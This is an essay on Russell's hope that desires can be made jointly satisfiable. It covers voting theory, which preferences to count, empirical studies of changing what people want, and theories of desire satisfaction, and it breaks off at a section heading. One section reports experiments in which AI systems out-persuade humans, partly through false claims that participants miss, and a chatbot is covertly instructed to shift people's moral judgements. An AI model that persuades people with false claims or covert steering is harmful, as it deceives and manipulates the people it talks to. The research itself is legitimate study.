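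The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, no option can beat the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, in a majority vote. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) explain in a survey that many impossibility theorems about collective choice no longer apply when preferences have this kind of structure. Some evidence suggests that discussing an issue can bring people's preferences closer to this structure.

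People can reach this kind of agreement while still wanting different things. Ann still wants a low tax and Cal still wants a high one, so their first choices still conflict. Only Cal's ranking of his two less-preferred options has changed. The result is stable, but two of the three voters don't get what they most want, and with a wider range of options, a voter at one end could get something she dislikes intensely. Single-peaked preferences are therefore useful for making decisions, but they don't provide the greater satisfaction that Russell hoped compossible desires would bring.

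### Which desire should give way?

Conflict between two desires is mutual, so we can't tell from the conflict alone which one to change. We could make Lewd and Prude tolerant, but we could also reconcile them by turning Lewd into a second Prude. Both would then want nobody to read the book, and neither would be disappointed. Russell himself wrote that people's desires can conflict without anyone being at fault.

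When desires conflict, Russell's test of right desires favours the one that can be satisfied together with more of the others. But suppose that ninety-nine people in a town want everyone to worship in the same way, and the hundredth wants to worship differently. His desire conflicts with ninety-nine others, while each of theirs conflicts only with his, so his fails the test and theirs pass. This seems wrong, especially if the test is supposed to guide schools and governments in deciding which desires to discourage.

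We can't tell whose desire is at fault just by asking how much satisfaction is possible. Everyone can be satisfied if the dissenter comes to share his neighbours' faith, or if the ninety-nine neighbours come to want only to worship in their own way. When the desires are equally strong, the total satisfaction is the same either way. Changing the dissenter may be easier, because it involves one person instead of ninety-nine, but that doesn't show that there was anything wrong with his desire.

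Russell might have replied that we should consider how a desire would fare among many different people, not only in one town. People of different religions can all satisfy a desire to worship in their own way, but they can't all satisfy a desire that everyone worship as they do. This is a good reason to prefer tolerance in a diverse world. It is less persuasive in an isolated town where almost everybody agrees, and the town's leaders could use it to justify keeping newcomers out.

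A similar problem arises from Russell's remark that most people will not want A to desire B's suffering, unless the community hates B. If the ninety-nine come to hate the dissenter, their desires for him to suffer can all be satisfied together and will conflict mainly with his own desires, so counting desires protects him least when he most needs protection.

### Leaving some desires out of the count

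One reply is that we shouldn't count all the desires. Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, discuss a distinction between *personal* preferences, about one's own life, and *external* preferences, about other people's. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) imagine that Mr A doesn't want to read a book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They argue that A's stronger desire needn't be morally more important, since he may have a right to decide what he reads, but that right doesn't cover what B reads.

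Harsanyi goes further and would exclude all external preferences when we add up what is good for society. On his view, the ninety-nine townspeople's desires about the dissenter's worship don't count, but everyone's desire to worship in their own way does, and those desires can all be satisfied together. Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude and Prude's wish to protect Lewd don't count either.

One argument for leaving out external preferences is that it treats people equally, by counting each person's interests once, however many others care about that person. Suppose two patients want equally strongly to live, but there is only enough medicine for one. One patient has ten devoted friends who want him to survive, and the other has none. If we count the friends' desires, the first patient gets the medicine because he is popular. Most people would think that the other has an equal claim to it.

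But the exclusion covers kind desires as well as unkind ones, including a mother's wish for her child to be happy. This weakens Russell's proposal less than it may seem, because we can still encourage people to care about each other for the cooperation it leads to, even if we don't count their caring as a further good. In the prisoner's dilemma, goodwill raises each player's own payoff from 1 to 3, and we can count that gain without adding anything for the pleasure they take in each other's success.

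A narrower rule would exclude only antisocial preferences, such as spite and envy. It would still count the mother's wish, but it wouldn't always help the dissenter. His neighbours may sincerely believe that he will go to hell unless he joins them. Their desire for him to give up his religion would then be benevolent, so the rule would count it.

It is also hard to say which preferences are external. If a man plays the drums at midnight, his neighbour's desire for him to stop is about what someone else does, but it is also about her own sleep. The townspeople could say that they want to live in a devout town, which sounds like a desire about their own lives. We need a view about which matters are a person's own business before we can draw the line. Some cases are easy, such as whether someone sleeps on his left side or his right, but people argue about religion, noise and education.

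This suggests that the exclusion relies on a standard that doesn't come from desires. Harsanyi would disagree, because he rejects any standard that is independent of human attitudes. He claims that the only relevant standards for judging a person's preferences are what that person would prefer if he were well informed and the "morally protected interests" of other people. To determine which interests morality protects, he uses the moral code that a rule utilitarian would choose, which is roughly the code that would best satisfy people's preferences if they followed it.

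The difficulty is knowing which preferences to count when choosing the code. If external preferences count, the best code for the town may be one that requires uniform worship. If they don't, the code will probably protect the dissenter, but only because we decided in advance to exclude his neighbours' wishes.

Harsanyi could perhaps argue that a code of tolerance would satisfy people best in the long run, even if we counted every desire, because it would prevent much fear and fighting. The exclusion would then be a useful rule that needed no further standard. The argument may well hold for large societies with many religions. But it would make a dissenter's protection depend on the facts about each society, and many people think a dissenter should be protected even in a town where persecution would cause little trouble.

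Sen and Williams describe a position in between. Perhaps a thing has value only if somebody wants it, but how much value it has depends both on how strongly people want it and on something else, such as a right. The dissenter's wish to worship in his own way could then matter more than his neighbours' wishes about him, even if theirs were stronger.

They also object that this position makes something very valuable while a person has even the faintest desire for it, but worthless once the desire disappears. This matters a great deal if other people can change desires. The town would do the dissenter a serious wrong by closing his chapel while he had even a slight wish to go there, but if it first extinguished that wish, closing the chapel would take away nothing of value. A theory that protects people's desires in this way also needs to explain when it is wrong to remove them.

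According to Sen and Williams, the economist James Mirrlees made a more practical proposal, which was to ignore some of the effects people have on each other in cases where A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what B reads. The idea seems to be that A shouldn't be able to restrict B over a complaint A could easily give up. This is plausible for minor irritations, but it favours a religious dissenter only if his neighbours could stop minding more easily than he could change his religion. They may be as unable to stop worrying about his soul as he is to believe what they believe.

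## How far can science change what people want?

Russell was confident that people's desires could become jointly satisfiable, "apart from comparatively unimportant exceptions". In a passage from *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes 366*, he reasoned that desires are "not an immutable datum" because circumstances, education and opportunity affect them. He thought that existing skills and a wider knowledge of economics and sociology could make the more destructive passions no more important than those that lead to private murder.

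The comparison with murder is ambiguous. Murder is rare partly because few people want to kill anyone, and partly because some who do want to are afraid of prison. To test Russell's claim, we need to know whether people's desires have changed or only their behavior.

It is harder to tell whether someone's desires have changed because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Suppose the boy with twelve chocolates starts sharing them. He may have come to want his companions to enjoy themselves, for its own sake. He may still care only about himself, but now believe that the others will share with him next week. Or he may have noticed that the teacher is watching. His behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but only a boy who cares about his companions would go on sharing if he knew that nobody would ever find out or repay him.

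Researchers can't observe desires directly, so they infer them from what people choose and say. The inference is strongest when people choose anonymously, give something up, and can't expect anything in return. How long a change in desire lasts also matters, because someone can feel generous for an afternoon without becoming a more generous person.

### Generosity in children

In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues used choices of this kind to test whether an adult's company can make children more generous. They recruited 590 families with young schoolchildren in the German cities of Bonn and Cologne. Each family had a low income, a single parent, or no parent with the school qualification needed for university. The researchers picked 212 families at random and passed their addresses to a mentoring charity. The other 378 served as a control group.

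The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students. Each spent about one afternoon a week with a child for up to a year, visiting a zoo, cooking or talking. Children spent about 92 hours with their mentors on average, and the programme cost roughly 1,000 euros per child per year.

Afterwards, the researchers measured three things that correspond fairly well to desire, belief and behaviour:

- To measure altruism, they asked each child to divide "stars", which could buy toys, with a child he or she would never meet. In one game, the child chose between one star each and two stars for himself or herself. In two others, the child could divide six stars in any way.
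- To measure trust, they asked the children how far they agreed with statements such as "One can trust other people".
- To measure everyday behaviour, they asked the mothers how considerate and helpful their children were.

Children whose families were offered a mentor scored 27.3 per cent of a standard deviation higher than the control group on the three measures combined. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. About three-quarters of these families got a mentor, and the estimated effect on children who had one was larger, at 39.8 per cent of a standard deviation. When the researchers analysed the measures separately, altruism and trust both rose. The mothers' ratings also rose, but by so little that chance could explain it.

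Two years after the programme ended, the difference in the combined score was still 21.7 per cent of a standard deviation, which is impressive for 92 hours of company. But the score includes trust, so we can't tell from it how much of the lasting change was in generosity and how much was in what the children believed about other people.

Kosse and colleagues took precautions in case the children were simply trying to please the interviewers. The interviewers didn't know which children had mentors or what the experiment was for, and nobody mentioned the mentoring during the interviews. The mentors didn't know what the researchers would measure, so they couldn't coach the children. Charities passed the stars on as toys to real children, so children who shared really gave something up. A child may still have shared because good children are supposed to, and not because she cared about the stranger.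 But even then she seems to have wanted to be fair when she had little to gain from it.

The change was probably small in absolute terms. After the programme, the children in the study gave away 39 per cent of their stars on average, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If altruism rose by as much as the combined score, a child who would have given away 39 stars in a hundred gave away about 43. We can't tell whether that would be enough to make cooperation the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which required each player to give the other's payoff at least two-thirds the weight of her own.

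Kosse and colleagues also estimated how the mentoring worked. The volunteers scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers in these families, and exposure to such a person explains an estimated 40 per cent or so of the effect. Spending more time on sociable activities explains another 20 per cent. These estimates assume, among other things, that mentoring didn't also change some unmeasured influence. But they fit two other results. The effect was largest for children whose mothers scored lowest, and the children did not become more patient or more willing to take risks, traits in which mothers and mentors hardly differed.

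Children seem to pick up the motives of adults they spend time with. Russell would have welcomed this, since he put so much faith in upbringing, but it makes mentoring hard to extend to every child. That would take far more mentors, and after the keenest volunteers had joined, the next recruits would presumably be less generous. A society doesn't have enough unusually generous adults to raise all its children's generosity this way.

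### Textbooks and political beliefs

Governments can reach many more people through schools. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks in high schools, one group of provinces at a time. The stated purpose, in a Ministry of Education document, was to give young people a "correct worldview" and a "correct value system". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University to find out whether the textbooks had worked.

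Provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years, which allowed a fairly clean comparison. In each province, students who entered high school one year studied the old textbooks, and those who entered the next year studied the new ones. The researchers compared the difference in attitudes between these two groups with the difference over the same years in provinces that didn't switch then. This removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces and of any change that affected all students of the same age.

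The new textbooks shifted students' attitudes to how officials govern, political institutions and the economy by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of both free markets and unconstrained democracy. The effects lasted several years after the students started using the books.

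Cantoni and colleagues also calculated *persuasion rates*, the share of people who adopt the intended view among those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. If 50 students in a class of 100 would have distrusted officials under the old textbooks, and the new ones persuade 4 of them to trust officials, the rate is 8 per cent. The median rate across all the questions was also 8 per cent, although for more than a quarter of them it was above 20 per cent. For comparison, earlier researchers had estimated a rate of about 3 to 8 per cent for the American television channel Fox News.

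But most of these were changes in students' beliefs about facts, such as whether officials take bribes and whether China is democratic. A student may want honest government just as much as before but now think she has it, and so be less inclined to quarrel with the government. If the textbooks were wrong about the officials, her contentment rests on a false belief, as did the agreement of the two men who both overestimated their chances in a duel.

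The textbooks were less effective at changing what students cared about. The government hoped students would favour protecting the environment, but their attitudes moved slightly in the other direction, by a statistically insignificant amount. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, and that the new books didn't emphasise the subject much. The students' sense of national identity hardly changed either.

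Students' behavior also changed little. They reported slightly more political activity and cooperation with ethnic minorities, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. But they did invest less in stocks and bonds, which could reflect either a new distaste for markets or a new belief that stocks and bonds are bad investments.

Peking University students had few chances to act on their political views, so the researchers also looked at a survey of the wider population, in which people who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest or to refuse to pay taxes. If trust has the same connection with behaviour among the students, the new textbooks would make them 15 to 20 per cent less likely to do either. That assumption is very uncertain, because people who trust officials may differ from others in many ways besides their trust.

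Other students might have responded more or less strongly. Peking University students are unusually good at learning what is in textbooks, but they also have a reputation for being unusually critical of the government. The result is still striking because these students knew that the Communist Party had approved their textbooks, and they could find other opinions on the internet.

### Growing up under a different system

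Three years of politics lessons are a small part of a person's education, and Russell had whole social systems in mind. The division of Germany from 1949 to 1990 comes closer to testing his claim, since East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans, especially older ones, still favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and predicted that the difference would disappear in 20 to 40 years.

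*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) returned to the question with a survey from 2017. The survey asked Germans whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people in need of care. In 1997, East Germans had been about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that this was only or mostly the state's job. By 2002, the gap had shrunk by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the group. It shrank much more slowly over the next fifteen years.

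The two sides were on course to agree on support for the unemployed by about 2025. On support for the sick, they were still 9.8 points apart in 2017, and at the recent pace that gap would take another 98 years to close. The gap on support for people in need of care would take 208 years. These figures are not reliable forecasts, since they extend a short trend over a very long time, but the original prediction of 20 to 40 years now looks optimistic.

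After 2002, individuals on average hardly moved closer together, and the gap kept shrinking mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Even among people born after reunification, those with parents from the East were more likely to favour the state than those with parents from the West, wherever they lived now. Those with Eastern parents had never experienced communism, so they had presumably learned this preference at home.

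The survey question comes closer to measuring a desire than the Chinese questions about bribery do, because it asks who *should* be responsible. But the answers can depend on beliefs too. Someone who thinks that private insurers cheat the sick may prefer the state only because they want sick people looked after. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary published by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought that the effect could come from indoctrination or simply from becoming used to an intrusive public sector. We can't tell which from the survey answers. We also can't tell whether East Germans cared more about the sick and the old than West Germans did, or just disagreed about who could be relied on to help them.

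Some economists doubt that communism caused the whole difference. They point out that East and West already differed before the division, and that certain kinds of people were more likely to leave the East before 1961. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the difference is larger among people who lived longer under the two systems, and that individuals changed their minds once the systems merged. The reply is reasonable, but its second part depends mostly on the years before 2002, since individual views hardly converged after that. Higher unemployment in the East also explains some, but not all, of the difference.

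If communism did cause the difference, Russell was right that institutions can change what people prefer, and the change can outlast the institutions by a generation. But the history also suggests a problem for his proposal, since a government that makes its citizens' desires compossible with each other may make them less compossible with the desires of people brought up under another government. While the two countries were separate, each could run its welfare system in the way its own people were used to. After reunification, East and West Germans had to share a system, and their preferences about it conflicted.

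### Conversations with machines

Mentors, textbooks and political systems take years to work. In the past few years, researchers have tried a much quicker method: having people talk to an AI system for a few minutes. The best evidence on how persuasive these systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people.

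In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with either a human persuader or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Their effects on agreement, compared with the control group, were as follows:

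| Persuader | Increase in agreement (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place. Even then, they matched it only when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and send them as slowly.

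AI systems seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. At full speed they made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

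If this explanation is right, the conversations changed people's beliefs about the policies more than their underlying desires. Someone who comes to support a new railway because she learns it will cut pollution probably wanted clean air already. She is like the pneumonia patient Ron, who needed to learn which medicine worked. But Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a policy, not why, so we can't rule out that some participants came to care about something new.

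In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured how much money people donated. After talking to an AI system or a canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than the control group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years.

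Giving away money is better evidence of a desire than ticking a box. But the researchers had instructed the AI system to explain what each donation would achieve, so the system may have persuaded people who already wanted to help children but doubted that a few pence would do any good. People also give away an unexpected bonus more easily than their wages.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of having talked to an AI system or to a canvasser. If the conversation had made people care more about poor children, we would expect at least some of them to go on giving more. The follow-up may have missed a small effect, but any that remained seems to have been much smaller than the original 21 pence.

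Changes in political attitudes lasted a little better. The researchers went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments between five and ten months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, though the drop is so large that this hardly matters.

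An earlier experiment suggests that much of the loss comes early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. The two results can't be plotted as a single curve, because the experiments used different AI systems and different people. Both also tested only short conversations on a given subject, while many people now talk to AI systems every day. These experiments don't show whether a hundred conversations over a year would together produce a lasting change, as a hundred hours with a mentor seem to.

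Speech and a visible character may add to the immediate effect. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people who talked aloud with an animated AI character, such as a beluga whale, chose more sustainable products on a screen than people who typed to a chatbot or had no conversation. The researchers followed up with 287 participants about two months later. But the follow-up results reflect each person's whole sequence of sessions, so they can't show how long the effect of the first conversation lasted.

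### Changing moral judgements

Political opinions depend heavily on facts, so perhaps it isn't surprising that information changes them. Moral judgements might better show a change in what people care about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

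The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above the midpoint of five, and for strictness when the rating was below five. The average rating for acts that people had judged severely fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had judged some acts mildly, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the control conversations barely changed.

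The changes lasted two weeks and, if anything, grew, but their size may be overstated. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance. The control ratings don't fully address this problem, since they started at an average of about 5.5 and had little room to move. Teng and colleagues report that further checks excluded this explanation. A simpler safeguard would be to have the chatbot push some people away from the middle and see whether their ratings followed.

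Even if the effect is entirely real, judging something wrong isn't the same as wanting it not to happen. Someone can decide that gossip is less wrong than she had thought and still want just as much not to hear it. The researchers also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, which is closer to asking what people want, but the results were weak. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people did not want significantly less punishment, either immediately or two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they wanted more punishment only at the follow-up.

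There is also some evidence that people can develop more intellectual humility, which is roughly a readiness to admit that one's views may be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a guided conversation with an AI system raised it by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect that had not faded after two weeks among 400 participants. Intellectual humility is a trait, not a desire, but increasing it might still help people whose quarrel depends on a mistaken belief, because they would be readier to discover the mistake.

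### Which conflicts have yielded?

How much this helps with the conflicts Russell cared about depends on what causes them. The evidence is strongest for conflicts caused by different beliefs. A new textbook can change beliefs for years, and a conversation can change them within 15 minutes, though most of the conversation's effect soon disappears. But both methods can also spread false beliefs. The same techniques that would reconcile Ron with his doctor could instead persuade both of them that he should take the useless medicine.

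The mentoring experiment gives some grounds for hope about scarcity. Children who were offered a mentor became more willing to give a stranger something they could have kept, and that willingness makes a shortage easier to share. Of these studies, this one comes closest to demonstrating a lasting change in what people want for its own sake. But the stakes were a few toys, and Kosse and colleagues didn't test whether the children would be as generous with something they badly wanted. The results therefore don't show that mentoring could settle a dispute over land or water.

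Conflicts over public policy seem to ease slowly, if the German case is typical. Most people there kept the preferences they had grown up with and passed some of them on to their children. West Germans also became more favourable to a role for the state between 1997 and 2017, so preferences can change a good deal without anyone planning it. When both groups are changing, a planner who tries to bring one group's preferences into line with the other's may find that the other's have changed too.

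None of these researchers measured whether people had stopped wishing to control how others live. The closest evidence is the results on punishment, which aren't encouraging. Tolerance requires a change in what people want to happen to others, and a milder opinion of others' conduct may not produce it. Prude might come to think that reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is only a small sin and still want to keep it away from Lewd. The townspeople might judge the dissenter less harshly but be no more willing to let him worship in his own way.

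Similarly, an increase in generosity doesn't necessarily mean a decrease in ill will. A child who keeps all her stars may be indifferent to the other child or may want him to have none, and if she can only give or keep, her choice looks the same either way. So average giving could rise because indifferent children became kinder, while spiteful ones stayed as they were. That would matter a great deal to Russell, who blamed much more of the world's misery on hatred than on indifference.

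Rivalry is harder still to assess from these experiments, because a child can be generous and also want very much to win. Researchers could test for it by changing the games slightly, so that a child must choose between one star for herself and none for the other child, or two for herself and three for the other. A child who cares only about her own stars will take two. One who takes one star gives up a star to be ahead, which makes sense only if she values each of the other child's stars at less than −1/3 of one of her own. If mentored children took the two stars more often than other children, and still did so years later, that would be good evidence that upbringing can weaken the desire for rank.

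## Is anyone better off with desires that are easier to satisfy?

Mentors and schools change people's desires slowly and only a little. Suppose a pill could change them overnight. Irene has wanted all her life to be a concert pianist, and she never will be. The pill would replace that wish with a wish to keep a garden, which she could satisfy at once because she has one behind her house. On an invented scale of strength, her wish to be a pianist is a 10 and the wish to garden would be a 6. The pill has no side effects and won't change anything else she wants.

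Irene wants to be a concert pianist but cannot become one, so the only way to satisfy her preferences is to change them. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that doing this sometimes seems morally right. If the good is the satisfaction of desire, it is hard at first to see what could be wrong with changing Irene's preferences. Yet many people would hesitate to take a pill that changed their preferences in this way, or to give it to a friend.

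### Two readings of the definition

Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguished two readings of the view that what is good depends on people's preferences. On the *satisfaction reading*, which Österberg defended, it is good that people's desires are satisfied. On the *object reading*, which Rabinowicz defended, the things people want are good. If Irene wants to be a pianist and becomes one, the satisfaction reading counts her getting what she wanted as good, while the object reading counts her being a pianist as good.

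The two readings have the same practical implications as long as desires stay the same, since the only way to satisfy Irene's wish is to make her a pianist. They differ when someone can change her desires. On the satisfaction reading, satisfying a wish to garden is good in the same way as satisfying her wish to play would have been, so the pill does some good. On the object reading, a life as a pianist is what's good, and the pill doesn't bring her any closer to it. It leads only to gardening, which she doesn't now care about. So she has a reason to replace a hard desire with an easy one only on the satisfaction reading.

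Russell remarked early in his career that we want objects, not the satisfaction of our wants. Irene, for example, surely wants to play Schubert to a full hall, not just to have some desire or other and satisfy it. But the remark doesn't settle which reading is correct, because what is good for Irene may differ from what she thinks about when she wants something. And Russell's 1954 argument depends on the satisfaction reading, because he recommended jointly satisfiable desires as a means to greater total satisfaction.

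Rabinowicz and Österberg traced their disagreement to two pictures of moral thinking. A *participant* imagines herself in each person's position and adopts that person's preferences, so a career as a pianist comes to attract her too. A *spectator* stands back from everyone's preferences and wishes people well. In a review of the article, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubted that standing back leads to the satisfaction reading. They asked why a spectator who cares nothing for music or gardens should care whether people get them. They thought the satisfaction reading more plausibly comes from utilitarians' concern with how well people fare, since faring well may be a matter of getting what one wants.

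The object reading has its own drawback. If we now want the rainforests to survive even in circumstances where nobody would care about them, it implies that their survival would be good in those circumstances, although it would satisfy no one. Rabinowicz accepted this implication. McNaughton and Garrard concluded that the object reading isn't a form of utilitarianism. The reading also seems to imply that, if we go by Irene's present preferences, a concert career would still be valuable after she had lost all interest in it.

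### Scoring the pill

Anyone who accepts the satisfaction reading still has to decide how to count. It helps to separate the two things the pill does. Imagine one pill that only removes Irene's wish to be a pianist and another that only adds the wish to garden. We can compare these with the original pill, which does both, and with leaving her alone:

| Option | Satisfied desire | Satisfied minus frustrated | Frustration only | Her present desire |
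| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pill | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Remove the wish to play | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Add the wish to garden | 6 | −4 | −10 | −10 |
| Do both | 6 | 6 | 0 | −10 |

No option scores higher than the original pill in any column. But the pill's benefit comes entirely from adding the new wish if we count only satisfied desires, as Russell's definition does, and entirely from removing the old wish if we count only frustration.

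The last column records only whether Irene gets what she wants now. She never becomes a pianist, whichever option she chooses, so by this measure the pill is neither better nor worse than no pill. People who would refuse it may feel that it betrays her desire to play, but wanting to play doesn't require wanting to keep that desire. She may also have a *second-order desire*, a desire about which desires to have. If she wants to remain someone who cares about music, the pill would frustrate that desire, giving her a reason to refuse it.

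So far we have assumed that Irene cannot succeed. Suppose instead that she has some chance if she keeps trying, and that the pill would end her attempts. If we count only satisfied desires, she should refuse the pill when her chance is better than 60 per cent, because 10 times 0.6 is 6. If we subtract frustrated desires, she should refuse only when it is better than 80 per cent. If we count only frustration, she should take the pill unless she is certain to succeed. Judged by her present desire, she should keep trying however small the chance. So if Irene has a 70 per cent chance of the career she has always wanted, she should give it up according to the second and third ways of counting.

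In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) argues that the underlying dispute is whether people benefit from acquiring new desires that they then satisfy. Many people would say they do, if they think of a friend who introduces them to a hobby they come to love. But some satisfied desires don't seem worth acquiring.

### Parfit's addict

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described a desire of this kind. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You will have plenty of the drug, so you will never have to wait, and you will spend the rest of each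 day as you do now.

You would probably prefer not to become addicted, and you would regret it afterwards, but your regret might well be weaker than your cravings. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 8 and each day's regret has a strength of 3. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, you gain 5 units a day, or 1,825 a year. Parfit thought it implausible that the drug would make your life better in this way.

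We might try to avoid this result by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejected this because it would imply that a man's agony isn't bad for him. A man in agony has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and he would prefer not to have this desire, since on Parfit's account his state wouldn't be painful if he didn't dislike it.

Parfit's own solution was to reject *summative* theories, which add up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones. He favored *global* theories, which count only her preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the cravings into account in forming that preference, so a global theory doesn't count them again.

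Parfit gave another example in which adding up satisfied desires seems to go wrong. You can have fifty years of happiness, love and great achievement, or an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On the adding view, the drab life comes out better if it lasts long enough. Adding also implies that a pill could compensate Irene for the loss of music by giving her enough trivial wishes, each for the next cup of tea. Parfit thought the fifty years would be better, and that he would probably prefer them whichever life he led.

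Global theories help less in Irene's case than in the addict's. The addict would rather not be addicted whether or not she takes the drug. Irene now prefers a life devoted to music, but after the pill she would prefer a life with a garden, so applying a global theory requires deciding which preference counts.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the addict's situation is possible, because it is hard to imagine someone badly wanting an injection, noticing that she is getting it and still wanting it as it happens, yet feeling no pleasure. Parfit himself believed that the experiences we want while we are having them are pleasant. If the injections are pleasant, the addict is like someone who looks forward to coffee every morning and always gets it. Heathwood adds that addictions, as psychologists define them, cause distress or harm. This case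 involves neither, so perhaps the word "addictive" makes us think that something bad is happening.

This makes the addict's life seem less objectionable, but it also suggests that the injections are worth having for the pleasure rather than the satisfied desire. Dietz quotes an example from Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that helps separate the two. After taking a pill, Kate wants the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House to be red, and someone paints it red. If Kate never sees the tree or hears about the paint, her desire is satisfied but she gets no pleasure from it, and it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour. Similarly, when we think an interest in gardening would be good for Irene, we probably have in mind the hours she would enjoy among her plants.

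### Desires as debts

Fehige concluded that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference at all, a doctrine he called *antifrustrationism*. On this view, frustrated desires are bad, but satisfied desires only avoid something bad. Dietz explains it with a comparison from the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested that creating an unsatisfied preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports views of this kind by arguing that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them.

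The debit view explains why the addict gains nothing. Each craving creates a debit that the next injection cancels, so only her regret affects the total, leaving her worse off by 3 units a day. The view also explains how a desire that wasn't worth creating can still be worth satisfying. Dietz imagines that a hypnotist makes someone want to own a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. Acquiring this desire doesn't seem to do her any good, but once she has it, getting the book does seem good for her. On the debit view, this is because the new desire creates a debit, which getting the book cancels.

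So people who accept this view have no reason to give Irene a wish to garden, but they have a reason to take away her wish to play, as strong as the wish itself. This reason applies even to people whose lives are going well. Suppose a man has desires with a total strength of 100 and satisfies all but 5 units' worth. His score is −5, and losing every desire would raise it to 0. Unless he can get everything he wants, he would be better off with no desires. Dietz adds that on this view even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and a life with any unsatisfied desire is worse. Fehige accepts these conclusions, but few others are likely to.

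Singer's comparison suggests one way to resist them. A debtor who forgets a debt still owes it, so perhaps the pill would only make Irene forget an unmet claim. This is fairly plausible for a lifelong ambition but much less so for a craving, since nobody thinks a smoker whose craving has passed is still owed a cigarette. Anyone who used this defence would need to explain why ambitions and cravings differ, and couldn't do so just by saying how much it hurts when they are frustrated.

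The debit view also seems to get the pill's two effects backwards. Most of Irene's friends would be glad if she took up gardening and sorry if she stopped caring about the piano. But the debit view implies that her new interest is worth nothing to her and that losing the old one only benefits her.

### Wanting what happens

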